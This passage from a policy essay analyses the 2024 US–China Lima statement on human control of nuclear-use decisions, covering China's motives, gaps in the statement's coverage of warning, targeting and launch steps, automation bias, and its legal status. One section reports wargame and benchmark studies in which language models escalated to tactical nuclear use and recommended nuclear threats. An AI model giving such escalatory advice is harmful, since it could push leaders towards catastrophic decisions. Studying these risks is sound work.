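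The Americans may have made some of these cuts themselves. In May 2024, Dean had already described the 2022 pledge in narrow terms, saying that in cases of nuclear use "that decision would only be made by a human being", according to Fox News. He was asking China to match a commitment about the decision, and China affirmed roughly that six months later. If the Chinese added anything, it was probably in the next sentence of the readout, which uses "prudent and responsible", a phrase Beijing had used before.

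Unofficial talks may also have helped. In a Track II dialogue, experts and former officials from two countries meet without authority to commit their governments, so they can try out ideas that diplomats cannot yet discuss. Dawn reported in November 2024 that "semi-official exchanges" on nuclear arms had resumed even though the official talks had stalled. Sullivan writes that leading thinkers in both countries have taken part in Track II efforts on AI, and he calls these discussions valuable. But he does not name any of them or credit them with any part of the Lima statement, and he argues that there is "no substitute" for direct talks between governments. Whether Track II influenced this particular sentence is therefore a guess.

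## Why did China hesitate, and why did it agree?

The Chinese government does not appear to have explained in public why it hesitated or why it agreed. Fortune (2024) reported that its embassy in Seoul had no immediate comment when China did not endorse the Seoul document in September 2024, and Dawn reported that its foreign ministry had none after Lima. Sullivan declined to explain China's decision, telling reporters, "You'd have to go to them on it," according to the White House transcript. The explanations below therefore draw on American officials, outside analysts, Chinese scholars and Chinese official papers on related subjects, and most of them rest on inference.

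### Arsenals, no first use and secrecy

China avoids negotiating about nuclear weapons with countries that have far more of them. In 2023 Deccan Herald reported that Chinese officials had refused even to discuss agreements limiting China's nuclear weapons. Officials with that outlook might see a sentence about AI as a first step toward talks about how many weapons China can have.

The gap in arsenals better explains why China avoided arms-control talks than why it hesitated over AI, because the Lima statement does not limit any weapon. Specialists treat the two subjects as separable. Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) predicted that the two presidents would not discuss the arsenal at their May summit but could make progress on the escalation risks of AI.

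Zhao's study for the Carnegie Endowment, *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy* (2024), described a related message from Chinese officials, that the two countries should stabilise their political relationship before they take on nuclear issues. China's conduct supports this account. On the day the study came out, the Foreign Ministry announced that it had suspended the arms-control consultations because of Taiwan. But the dispute over Taiwan was no closer to being resolved in November, when Xi listed it first among his red lines. Either Beijing thought relations were stable enough to agree to one sentence on nuclear weapons, or it did not count the sentence as a nuclear issue of the usual kind.

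China may also have wanted the United States to promise no first use before it discussed smaller measures. China is the only nuclear-armed country with an unconditional no-first-use policy, according to *China and the International Debate on No First Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Zhao, 2021), and Dawn reported that Chinese officials urged the other powers to adopt the same policy in 2024. The argument for this is reasonable, since a promise that a human will decide is not very reassuring if that human reserves the right to strike first. However, no Chinese official appears to have made the sentence on AI conditional on no first use, and China agreed to it even though the United States had not changed its policy.

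There is better evidence that secrecy matters to Beijing. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman 2026) found that Chinese official papers have offered principles rather than operational details about the nuclear force. Most of what outsiders know about its command system comes from secondary sources. A promise about AI invites questions about which systems use it and who supervises them. Sun Chenghao, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, writes in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (2026) that nuclear weapons are so sensitive that mutual transparency will be hard to achieve in the near term. Sun therefore advises the two governments to deepen their agreement on principles rather than rush into substantive military talks.

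The Lima statement follows that advice almost exactly, since it states a principle and requires neither government to disclose anything. Secrecy is therefore a weak reason for China to resist the statement, though it is a good reason to resist detailed talks after Lima.

### Suspicion of an American proposal

Some American accounts attribute China's hesitation to the fact that the proposal came from the United States. Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon*, written after the Woodside summit of November 2023, suggested "reactive devaluation", a bias that makes an offer look worse because an adversary has made it. The United States had already promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human in the loop for decisions on nuclear use, so it would have given up nothing new by promising the same thing to China. Beijing could have seen the proposal more as a request to adopt American policy than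 as a bargain.

Sullivan later made a similar point in The Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), saying that the Chinese "naturally view" any American initiative to limit a capability as "a trap". Four people who attended the Geneva talks of May 2024 told the newspaper that the Chinese delegates dismissed American fears of runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls.

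Beijing has made the same complaint in official papers, without naming the United States. In a 2021 position paper on military AI, it opposed "overstretching the notion of national security" and called for the removal of "man-made barriers" in science and technology. A government that thinks Washington uses security as a pretext to hold back Chinese technology will probably be wary when Washington proposes a security rule about technology.

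Suspicion of this kind makes agreement slow but not impossible, which fits what happened. Sullivan told PBS that the sentence took "nearly a year to negotiate" because China had never before made an agreement with the United States on AI and nuclear weapons. (Elsewhere he has said "more than a year". If the shorter figure is right, the negotiation began just after Woodside and not before it.)

Sullivan also points to Russia, which had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies. He writes that talks with the United States on AI and nuclear security "would open daylight" between Russia and China. Sullivan's reading is plausible, but no Chinese source appears to confirm it. China had already split from Russia on military AI at least once. In February 2023 it endorsed a call to action in The Hague, as did every other permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia, according to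 Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit*. But nuclear weapons are a more sensitive subject, and China may have been less willing to leave Russia isolated on them.

### The forum or the principle?

China had accepted a version of the principle years before the Lima meeting. In December 2021, it submitted the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People’s Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* to a conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty. China wrote in the paper that "relevant weapon systems must be under human control" and that countries must try to ensure people can suspend them whenever necessary.

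Beijing's wording goes further than the Lima statement in some ways. "Must" is stronger than "affirmed the need to", and the ability to suspend a weapon at any time is a concrete requirement. Beijing also called for training operators, holding humans ultimately responsible, and avoiding the "premature use" of technologies that might have serious consequences. But it did not say which weapon systems were "relevant", and it did not mention nuclear weapons. Leaving out nuclear weapons is weak evidence of reluctance, because the treaty deals with conventional weapons.

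The position paper also contains the phrase "prudent and responsible", so Beijing was using it well before its 2023 initiative on AI governance. China (2022) repeated the phrase in another UN working paper.

The position paper also sets out how Beijing wanted countries to make the rules, calling for multilateral talks that lead to a "universal international regime" based on broad consensus. Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence* reports that at the Hague summit, China also recommended working through the UN. Two days after the Seoul summit of September 2024, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning again called for consensus through dialogue and an "open, just and effective mechanism", according to Global Times' *Chinese delegation elaborates on China’s principles of AI governance at summit* (2024). This suggests that China disliked the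 Seoul document because of where it came from, not because it wanted machines to control nuclear weapons.

Arthur Herman of the Hudson Institute, a conservative American think tank, gave Fox News (2024) a cruder explanation, attributing the refusal to China's general opposition to signing multilateral agreements. That is hard to reconcile with China's repeated calls for a universal agreement. Amber Wang's 2023 article in the South China Morning Post reported a more convincing view from analysts, who thought China was more interested in multilateral discussion than in limiting its own military options.

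China's record on four texts allows a rough test.

| Text | Who led it | Human control | China's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to action, The Hague, February 2023 | Netherlands and South Korea | Humans stay "responsible and accountable" for decisions | Endorsed |
| Political declaration, November 2023 | United States | Nuclear clause dropped | Did not endorse |
| Seoul document, September 2024 | South Korea and partners | Covers "all actions" critical to nuclear decisions | Did not endorse |
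| Lima statement, November 2024 | United States and China | Covers the decision to use nuclear weapons | Affirmed |

China probably endorsed the Hague text. Saalman writes that it did not, but Reuters, Just Security and Courthouse News all listed China among the supporters soon after the summit. The Hague and Seoul summits belonged to the same series, so if China endorsed the first text and not the second, it can't have been objecting only to the forum.

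The nuclear clause can't be the whole objection either, since China stayed out of the American declaration even after the United States had removed that clause. The record best fits a government that avoids texts led by Washington and, in other forums, accepts modest statements but not demanding ones, though this is based on only four cases. A fifth case fits only in part. Neither China nor the United States is among the 45 endorsers of the series' 2026 summit document, as listed in Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026). China therefore stayed out even after it had accepted the principle in Lima, and even though Washington had not endorsed the text.

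The breadth of the Seoul document may have been one reason China hesitated. Its nuclear clause also covered the steps that inform a decision, and China has reasons to want AI in those steps. Saalman notes that AI could help the Chinese missile force sift large amounts of data and pass on warnings quickly. Zhang Dongdong of Dalian Maritime University, one of the Chinese scholars in Saalman's survey, argued in 2022 that AI could make early warning more reliable and so reduce misjudgement. Sun calls a complete ban on AI in NC3 "unrealistic" and wants both governments to consider its benefits. Jamestown, an American research group that follows China, describes the decision to bring AI into NC3 as far more complex than the decision to keep a human in the loop.

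A government that wanted to keep these options open would find the Lima statement easier to accept than the Seoul one. This is an inference, and China could have endorsed the Seoul document without giving up those options. That document called for human involvement but did not rule out AI, and the United States endorsed it while pursuing AI for its own command system. Still, the difference in breadth is one of the few explanations based on a difference between the text China refused and the one it accepted.

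### Reasons to agree

The principle of human control suited the Chinese Communist Party, which reserves the nuclear decision for its top leaders. According to a US-commissioned study cited by Saalman, orders in a nuclear campaign would most likely go straight from the Central Military Commission to the launch units, bypassing the joint command that runs other operations. Leaders who leave their generals out of the chain of command are unlikely to want a machine in it. Lonergan writes in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) that China sees the security risks of AI partly as risks to the regime and the party. A specialist told Breaking Defense (2023) before the Woodside summit that "even the craziest dictator can probably agree" on human control. The evidence about the command structure is fairly good, but its link to Xi's consent is an inference.

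Chinese experts also worried about AI and nuclear war, but their concerns often differed from those of American experts. In a 2018 Tsinghua University report summarised by Saalman, Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng start from the need for forces that can survive an attack and retaliate. They feared that AI would help the United States find and track mobile missile launchers. Even if it couldn't find them all, doubt about whether enough would survive could weaken deterrence. Leaders would then feel more pressure to strike first, and an arms race might push countries to deploy unsafe AI. Beijing's 2021 position paper expresses these worries more mildly, warning of "strategic miscalculation" and damage to the strategic balance.

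This is compatible with the dismissiveness of the Chinese delegates in Geneva, who were responding to a different fear, that an advanced AI might escape human control. Chen and Zhu were worried about AI that works as intended for the other side. Sullivan told The Times that Xi and Wang Yi seemed convinced, in private, that the technology required some cooperation, but felt much less urgency than the Americans and expected a long process. Real concern about AI therefore helps explain why China was willing to talk. It explains less well why China agreed to this particular sentence, since keeping the launch decision in human hands does not protect Chinese launchers from American sensors.

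Unofficial talks may have brought the two sides closer. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* credits five years of Track II meetings, which Brookings convened with a Tsinghua research centre, with laying the groundwork for the agreement. Brookings has an interest in the success of its own project, and it does not explain how the idea got from the meetings to Xi. Its claim is some evidence that the meetings influenced the agreement, but not proof.

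The form of the Lima statement was convenient as well. China did not have to join an American-led list or sign anything, and it could publish the sentence in its own readout. It did have to set aside its stated preference for multilateral rules. Sun seems aware of the tension, insisting that cooperation on AI is not meant to create a "G2" of the two great powers. Sun proposes that they encourage Britain, France and Russia to adopt the same principle and then take it to the UN. (Britain and France had in fact made a broader pledge in 2022.)

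China may also have wanted to look responsible. *Behind Beijng's proposal to regulate military applications of AI*, from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian research centre, gives this as the purpose of the 2021 position paper. After Lima, China (2025) told a UN meeting that it had consistently taken a "responsible and constructive approach" to military AI, and its Ministry of Foreign Affairs described its record similarly in April 2025. Sun calls the Lima consensus "a clear red line" for military AI, which is more flattering than its wording supports. These statements show how Chinese officials and scholars want others to see the country, but they do not prove that image was the motive in November 2024.

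### What changed between September and November 2024?

Most of China's reasons for hesitating still applied when Biden and Xi met in Lima. The American arsenal was still far larger, the United States still had no policy of no first use, China was as secretive about its forces as before, and Xi was still complaining about export controls. China had also had most of its reasons for agreeing for years. The party had controlled the decision to use nuclear weapons for decades, and Chinese scholars had been writing about AI and deterrence since at least 2018. These reasons can explain why the negotiation was difficult and why it eventually succeeded, but not why China agreed when it did.

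Four things did change in those two months:

- **American policy.** In October the Biden administration issued a memorandum that, according to Nover, explicitly prohibited using AI to get around the existing protocols for launching nuclear weapons. This might have reassured Beijing. But the United States had been making similar promises since 2022 without moving China, and on Lawfare's reasoning another free American promise would have made a bargain less attractive.
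- **China's reputation.** After Seoul, headlines around the world reported that China had refused to keep AI away from nuclear weapons. Affirming the principle in Lima was a cheap way to correct that impression. No direct evidence shows that this influenced Xi.
- **The US election.** Trump won on 5 November. In Lima, Xi said that China wanted a "smooth transition" in relations, so a friendly result with Biden may have appealed to him. On the other hand, Beijing could have saved its consent and sold it to Trump.
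- **The occasion.** Lima was the last chance for Biden and Xi to announce anything together as presidents. A summit gives officials a deadline, and a sentence that both sides have nearly settled is an obvious thing to finish.

Of these explanations, the election is the easiest to overrate. By Sullivan's account, the negotiation began about a year before the Lima meeting, when nobody knew who would win. Xi might have had time to approve a finished text in the eleven days between the election and the meeting, but that was hardly long enough to overcome a year of reluctance.

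The summit can't fully explain China's agreement, because Biden and Xi had also held one at Woodside, where China could have agreed to a bilateral sentence in the same form and did not. The main difference between Woodside and Lima was a year of private negotiation, possibly over a text that became narrower. If so, China's position probably moved gradually during 2024, its refusal in Seoul was a rejection of a different document and not of the principle, and the summit determined when it agreed. This explanation fits the timing best, but it is also an inference, and it depends heavily on Sullivan's account. A draft from the summer of 2024, or a Chinese negotiator's account, would show whether Beijing had already accepted the idea when its delegates went to Seoul.

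## What would count as human control, and what does the sentence leave out?

The Lima statement's narrow wording, which may have helped China accept it, leaves out most of the steps from warning to launch. The statement clearly rules out a machine that decides by itself to fire nuclear weapons, but it is much less clear what else it rules out.

On a loose reading, human control exists whenever a person gives the order. A strict reading would also require that the person could realistically have refused, which takes time, evidence that does not all come from one machine, and some idea of how that machine can fail. The word "maintain" favours the loose reading because it treats existing arrangements as human control. If control required more than a few hurried minutes to decide, the United States did not meet that standard when Biden affirmed the principle.

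### Step by step from sensor to launch

Perry World House argues that the military effects of AI run through organisations rather than through the abilities of any one model. A nuclear order is the work of a large organisation, and AI could enter it almost anywhere. Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019), in *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, divide the American process into three phases: assessing the situation, developing and comparing options, and directing the force. (Congress had asked for the study because it worried about how little time a president would have.)

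The Lima statement covers only the moment in this process when the president chooses. The three-power pledge of 2022 extends to all three phases because it includes actions "critical to informing and executing" that choice.

| Step | What AI could do | Does the Lima statement exclude it? | Does the 2022 pledge require people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Pick out rocket plumes in satellite data | No | Probably |
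| Assessment | Merge sensor reports and estimate whether an attack is real | No | Yes |
| Options | Draft, rank or discard strike plans | No | Yes |
| Decision | Choose whether to fire | Yes | Yes |
| Transmission | Write, check and send the order | No | Yes |
| Launch | Replace the crews who turn the keys | Probably not | Yes |
| Flight | Change the target | Unclear | Probably |

Detection already depends heavily on computers. AI might be better than older software at telling a rocket plume from a fire or reflected sunlight, and few people would object to using it for that.

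Assessment is more sensitive, because it relies on checking satellite data against radar data, a method the Nautilus Institute calls "dual phenomenology". A program that merged the two into a single probability would be quicker and might well be more accurate on average. But it would weaken the check, because one fault in the program could corrupt both sets of data. The Lima statement would allow such a program to replace the officers altogether.

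Whoever drafts the options has a lot of influence, though it is easy to overlook. Blair (2018) writes in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* that the president's briefcase includes a single page showing the main options as a graphic. Chambers and colleagues recommended better tools for presenting information to a president in a crisis, and Lonergan lists decision support and targeting recommendations among the military uses of AI. If software drew up the page and left out the option of waiting, a president could still ask about it, but might not think to in a conversation of a few minutes.

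According to Blair, staff in the Pentagon command centre listen to the president's call and start preparing the order before the president has finished deciding. Software could do their job and the launch crews' job without breaching the Lima statement, because the president would still have made the decision. But replacing the crews would remove a safeguard against accidental and unauthorised launches.

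The 2022 pledge covers more steps than the Lima statement but does not require much at any one of them. It does not ban AI anywhere or define "critical", and "involvement" could mean little more than an officer watching a screen. Still, removing that officer would break the 2022 pledge but not the Lima statement.

### How many minutes are left?

A rough calculation of how much time a president would have to question a warning starts from the 30-minute flight from Russia and the ten minutes or so that radars need to confirm a launch. The NZ Herald quotes Blair as saying that satellites would detect the booster of a North Korean missile within one minute, and the same should be roughly true of a Russian one. Blair writes that the briefing may shrink to 30 seconds and up to 400 land-based missiles could be on their way within five minutes of the president's order.

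| Step | Minutes it takes | Minutes left |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites detect the launch | 1 | 29 |
| Radars confirm it | 9 | 20 |
| An officer gives the shortest briefing | 0.5 | 19.5 |
| The order goes out and missiles leave their silos | 5 | 14.5 |

The result, 14.5 minutes, is an upper limit because it includes no time for judging whether the data are right, getting the president and advisers on the line, or leaving a margin before the warheads arrive. Published estimates are all lower. Brown and Lewis quote "at most twelve minutes" in *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate*. The Congressional Research Service reports estimates of less than ten, and Blair writes of six or less in some high-threat situations. The lowest estimate is in Lewis's *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, which gives the president two to three minutes at best. The estimates probably differ mainly in how long they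 allow for assessment and consultation, since the flight time is not in dispute.

A missile from a nearby submarine would arrive in half the time, and the same subtractions would exceed its flight time, although radars would probably detect the launch sooner. A president who wanted to fire before the missile landed might have to rely on satellite data alone.

If AI cut four minutes from the assessment, the president would have ten minutes to decide instead of six. But someone would have to spend part of those four minutes checking the software's answer. Otherwise, the president would only have longer to think about an unchecked answer.

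The deadline applies only to a president who wants to fire before the missiles land. Waiting out the attack before responding removes the deadline, but at what the Council on Foreign Relations calls a "catastrophic cost" if the attack is real. Outsiders know too little about China's procedures to do the same calculation for Xi.

### How a warning can settle the outcome

Suppose a program reports a 98 per cent chance that 200 missiles are on their way and will destroy most of the American silos in 15 minutes. Every general on the call has seen the same number. The president has six minutes to decide and no other source of information. If the president orders a strike, a person has made the decision, which is consistent with the Lima statement. Yet the program supplied nearly all the information behind that decision, and a lower number would probably have led to a different one.

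Blair thinks the command system itself adds to the pressure. Officers run through checklists and expect the president to approve retaliation at once, a practice known as "jamming" the president. He quotes General Lee Butler, a former head of the strategic forces, who said the system was "structured to drive the president invariably toward a decision to launch under attack".

Defenders of the system reply that a president would be unlikely to read an ambiguous warning as an all-out attack, according to the Congressional Research Service, and Chambers and colleagues stress that a president never has to fire. Blair wanted to abolish launch on warning, so he had reason to present it as dangerous, and outsiders cannot check all of his evidence. The National Security Archive (2019) reported that the Pentagon had classified one study of launch on warning, apparently Blair's, so highly that it has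 proved impossible to find.

A president with no independent evidence can do little except believe or disbelieve a warning, even though the warning does not compel the president to fire.

The best-known case of a person disbelieving a computer's warning of attack is the Soviet false alarm of 26 September 1983. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty that night in a bunker near Moscow that received data from the Soviet early-warning satellites. The computer reported that the United States had launched a missile, then four more, and rated the warning as highly reliable. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. He later explained that a real first strike would have involved far more than five missiles, that he did not fully trust the new satellite system, and that the ground radars had detected nothing. He also admitted that he had been far from certain. The satellites had apparently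 mistaken sunlight reflecting off high clouds for rocket exhaust.

Petrov had no authority to fire anything, and his superiors might have doubted the warning without his help, so the popular claim that he single-handedly prevented a nuclear war goes too far. But his judgement mattered during assessment, a step that the Lima statement does not cover. Under that statement, the Soviet Union could have replaced him with a program that passed the alarm straight to the leadership, as long as a leader still made the final choice. The 2022 pledge would have kept a person in his job, because his report informed the decision.

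A modern AI model could probably also work out that five missiles would be a strange first strike. Petrov's advantage was knowledge from outside the satellite system. A second program with the same data and blind spots would be a weaker check, however well it reasoned.

Some false alarms go past the duty officer to the head of state. In January 1995 the Russian warning system reacted to a rocket that American and Norwegian scientists had launched to study the northern lights, and aides brought the nuclear briefcase to President Boris Yeltsin, according to Brown and Lewis. Blair writes that even the closest calls of the Cold War never reached an American president, but that officers have since alerted presidents several times to ambiguous launches. There are now more missile tests to track, and it is harder to tell which are threats.

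### Would people overrule the machine?

Researchers have tested how readily people defer to AI in security tasks, though not in nuclear ones. The largest experiment, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from a picture whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. An adviser, described as an AI or a human analyst, then gave a recommendation that was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answers.

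People in the middle of the range for knowledge and experience of AI were the most likely to switch their answers after AI advice. Their estimated chance of switching was 25 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience and 16 per cent for those with the most. The differences are modest, and switching isn't always a mistake, since the AI was often right. People who had got every practice round wrong switched more than 25 per cent of the time after AI advice, compared with 18 per cent for those with perfect scores. Presidents get little practice at reading missile warnings, so they may be more like the people who did badly in practice.

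Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. Looking only at the easier rounds, they found that cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the public group in 9.0 per cent.

Those percentages understate automation bias because they appear to include trials in which the AI was right. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as practice scores, they estimated that cadets had an 8.3 per cent chance of following it, compared with 18.2 per cent for the public.

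Kahn and colleagues probably overstate how often people reject correct AI advice. They also report that both groups did so in about 45 per cent of trials, which would suggest that distrust of machines is the bigger problem. But the 702 members of the public each did five easier rounds and had an AI adviser in about 45 per cent of them, or about 1,580 trials in all. Kahn and colleagues analysed 1,592, so their total seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the person's first answer and there was no reason to switch.

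Both kinds of error have killed people. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents in 2003 in which failures in the Patriot air-defence system's automated tracking and identification contributed to three deaths. Kahn and colleagues give the opposite example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected the result. Overruling a machine helps only if the person is right. With nuclear warnings, believing a false alarm is the worse error because it may start a nuclear war. A president who disbelieves a real attack may lose the missile silos but still have submarines.

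The results are weak evidence of how a president or a general would behave. The cadets earned a little course credit for looking at pictures of planes, and nobody's life depended on their answers. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was more familiar. The experiments also did not test whether people fail to act when a machine gives no alert. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a system that is consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. This is worrying for early warning, because people would find it very hard to doubt a system that had been right for twenty years, even when it was wrong.

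### What language models recommend

A leader might also get advice from a language model, or from staff who had used one. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. They played 21 games against one another and against copies of themselves, totaling 329 turns. In each turn a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The game occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one to simulate accidents.

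Claude reached at least the level of tactical nuclear use in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, only because the accident rule raised its already extreme choices to the maximum. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

Time pressure seemed to have a large effect on one model, GPT-5.2, which reached tactical nuclear use in 17 per cent of games without a deadline and in every game with one. This is worrying because a real warning comes with a deadline. But the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so Payne could not fully separate the two effects.

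The game differed from real decision support. The models played leaders, not advisers, and their briefings gave those leaders personalities, including one described as "unpredictable", so some of the recklessness may reflect the roles they were assigned. Every game ended with a winner, which may also have encouraged the models to fight on. The percentages rest on small numbers. Each model played 14 sides, so Gemini's 7 per cent rate of all-out war comes from a single game.

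*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a larger and newer test, had less alarming results. The researchers put multiple-choice questions to eight models from American and Chinese developers: Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM-4.7, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3. They wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and varied the country the model was advising. Each model answered every version five times, which produced about 380,000 answers.

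In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time, and Claude never did. The models recommended nuclear threats more often, at 8 to 22 per cent depending on the model. They chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. This difference may reflect real differences in strategy rather than bias.

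The answers also varied when the same question was repeated. A model gave the same answer all five times to only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, and for 24 per cent it gave a nuclear answer in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. If an officer asked once and passed on the reply, chance could determine whether the president's options included a nuclear threat.

Payne concluded that the taboo on nuclear weapons did not restrain the models, while Jensen and colleagues found behaviour consistent with it. The studies' designs probably explain most of the difference. Jensen and colleagues asked models to recommend one of five options, whereas Payne's models spent many turns in a fight they might be losing. A model could easily be restrained in one setting and reckless in the other. Neither test included people who could question the advice, and Jensen and colleagues did not compare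 the models' answers with those of human experts. They also asked questions only in English and left out options such as requesting more information. Their results apply only to the versions they tested, which newer models have since overtaken.

The finding about threats shows another gap in the Lima statement. Because threatening to use nuclear weapons is not using them, a government could let a machine recommend or even issue nuclear threats without violating the statement's wording.

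### Hard cases

The Soviet Union is the country known to have come closest to automatic retaliation. Its leaders feared that an American strike would kill them before they could respond. Brown and Lewis describe Perimeter, the "semi-automatic" system meant to solve this problem, which the Soviet government approved for development in 1974 and deployed in 1985. It relied on command missiles, kept in very strong silos, that carried radio equipment instead of warheads. They would fly over the country and broadcast the launch order to any surviving missiles.

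In most published accounts, Soviet leaders had to activate Perimeter in a crisis. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions and contact with the leadership was lost, a small crew in a bunker could launch the command missiles. Perimeter satisfies the loose reading of human control because of that crew, although the people in control would be junior officers who could not ask anyone what to do.

The case is harder without the crew, because a machine would determine whether the conditions had been met and nobody could stop it if the sensors were wrong. A government could argue that its leader had made the decision in advance by switching the system on, but such an arrangement goes against the most natural meaning of control over the decision, even if the machine is too simple to count as AI. Governments have reason to be tempted by such a system. Payne cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz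 which suggest that nuclear threats may be more believable when an automated system backs them, because people have less control over whether to carry them out.

A leader who approves every recommendation also passes the loose test. The approval rate alone reveals little, since a person who agrees with a good adviser a hundred times may have thought carefully each time. It matters more whether that person would have noticed a bad recommendation. The researchers could check this in the aircraft experiments because they knew the right answers, but in a nuclear crisis nobody would know them until afterwards. The Lima statement has no standard for how much attention a leader must give a recommendation.

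If software changes a missile's target after the launch order, it is unclear exactly what the president decided. Blair writes that an American launch order specifies a war plan and a time to begin the strike. A small correction to reach a mobile launcher named in that plan would arguably carry out the president's decision. Redirecting the missile from a remote silo to a command post inside a city would not, because the president never chose to attack the city. The Lima statement can be read as covering the second change if "the decision to use" includes the choice of target, but a government could say that the president had decided to use the weapon and the software only aimed it. The 2022 pledge handles this case better because aiming is part of executing the decision.

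The Lima statement does not cover an AI-planned attack with conventional weapons on the other side's nuclear forces, since the attacker uses no nuclear weapons. Such an attack may still be one of the likelier ways for AI to contribute to a nuclear war. Kahn and colleagues report that in the war against Iran, American forces relied heavily on the Maven Smart System, an AI system that helps identify targets. It reportedly brought information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. In a war over Taiwan, similar software might recommend striking a Chinese missile base without detecting that some of the missiles there could carry nuclear warheads. If China then answered with nuclear weapons, as its officials have privately reserved the right to do, Xi could make that decision himself, which would meet the Lima statement's requirement of human control.

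AI could also help an intruder break into a nuclear command network. Blair warned of cyberattacks that could forge a president's commands and the codes that authenticate them. Since launch crews can check only the codes, a successful forgery would take the decision away from the president. That would be a loss of human control, but it is unclear whether either government would have gone against the Lima statement. The attacked government would not have handed the decision to a machine, and the statement does not ask the two countries to stay out of each other's networks.

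An intruder who fed false data into an early-warning system would not need to forge an order. The president would still decide whether to fire, so under the loose reading, humans would still be in control even if the deception worked.

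## Does the statement bind either country's law or nuclear doctrine?

The Lima statement almost certainly created no legal obligation for either country, and neither government appears to have changed its laws or its nuclear doctrine because of it. The United States already had a broader rule of its own. China has published little about human control of nuclear weapons apart from the statement.

### What would make it binding?

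The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, whatever its title and however many documents it consists of. China has joined the convention. The United States has not ratified it but accepts many of its rules as customary law. Whether a text is a treaty depends mainly on whether the governments meant to take on legal duties, which judges infer from the wording and the circumstances.

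Governments also make political commitments, which are promises they do not intend to be legally binding. These are quick to make and usually need no approval from a legislature. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, for example, 35 countries promised to respect one another's borders and their citizens' rights. The Act is long and detailed, and national leaders signed it, but it is not a treaty because they made clear they did not intend it to be one.

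The Lima statement gives a lawyer much less to work with. It exists only in two unsigned readouts, which say nothing about when the commitment starts, how a government could withdraw or what happens in a dispute. "Affirmed the need to" does not name anything that either government must do. Neither government appears to have registered the statement with the United Nations, as the UN Charter requires for treaties. (That alone would not settle the matter, since governments sometimes fail to register genuine treaties.)

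Sullivan's remarks in Lima also suggest a political commitment rather than a legal one. According to the White House transcript, he called human control a basic principle to build on, and said the incoming administration would make its own decisions about carrying it forward. A treaty binds a country whoever is president, so an official who believed the United States had taken on a legal duty would more naturally have said that Trump would inherit it. Sullivan was giving unscripted answers to reporters, so his wording is only supporting evidence.

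### The argument that it binds anyway

Sullivan also said that the readout would state the sentence "as an agreement". The International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, has sometimes found binding agreements in informal papers. In 1994 it held that Qatar and Bahrain were bound by meeting minutes that their foreign ministers had signed, even though Bahrain's minister said he had never meant to make a treaty. In 1978 it accepted that an unsigned communiqué could in principle be binding, but decided that the one issued by the Greek and Turkish prime ministers was not.

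The Qatar–Bahrain minutes, however, set out a procedure in which Saudi Arabia would go on mediating until a set date, after which the dispute could go to the court. A judge could tell whether Qatar and Bahrain had followed that procedure, but not whether the United States and China had complied with a sentence that affirms a need for human control.

A better argument is that a country can sometimes bind itself by making a public declaration, even without an agreement. In 1973 Australia and New Zealand sued France over its nuclear tests in the atmosphere above the South Pacific. While the cases were pending, the French president's office announced that France would be ready to move to underground tests after the 1974 series. President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing and his ministers then said publicly that the 1974 atmospheric tests would be the last. In its *Nuclear Tests* judgments of December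 1974, the International Court of Justice held that these declarations legally bound France, although no other country had accepted them or offered anything in return. It then dismissed the cases because Australia and New Zealand had got what they wanted.

One could argue that Biden and Xi did the same. Presidents have the authority to commit their countries, and each government published the sentence under its own name. On this view, each country is bound by its own readout, so the lack of a joint text doesn't matter.

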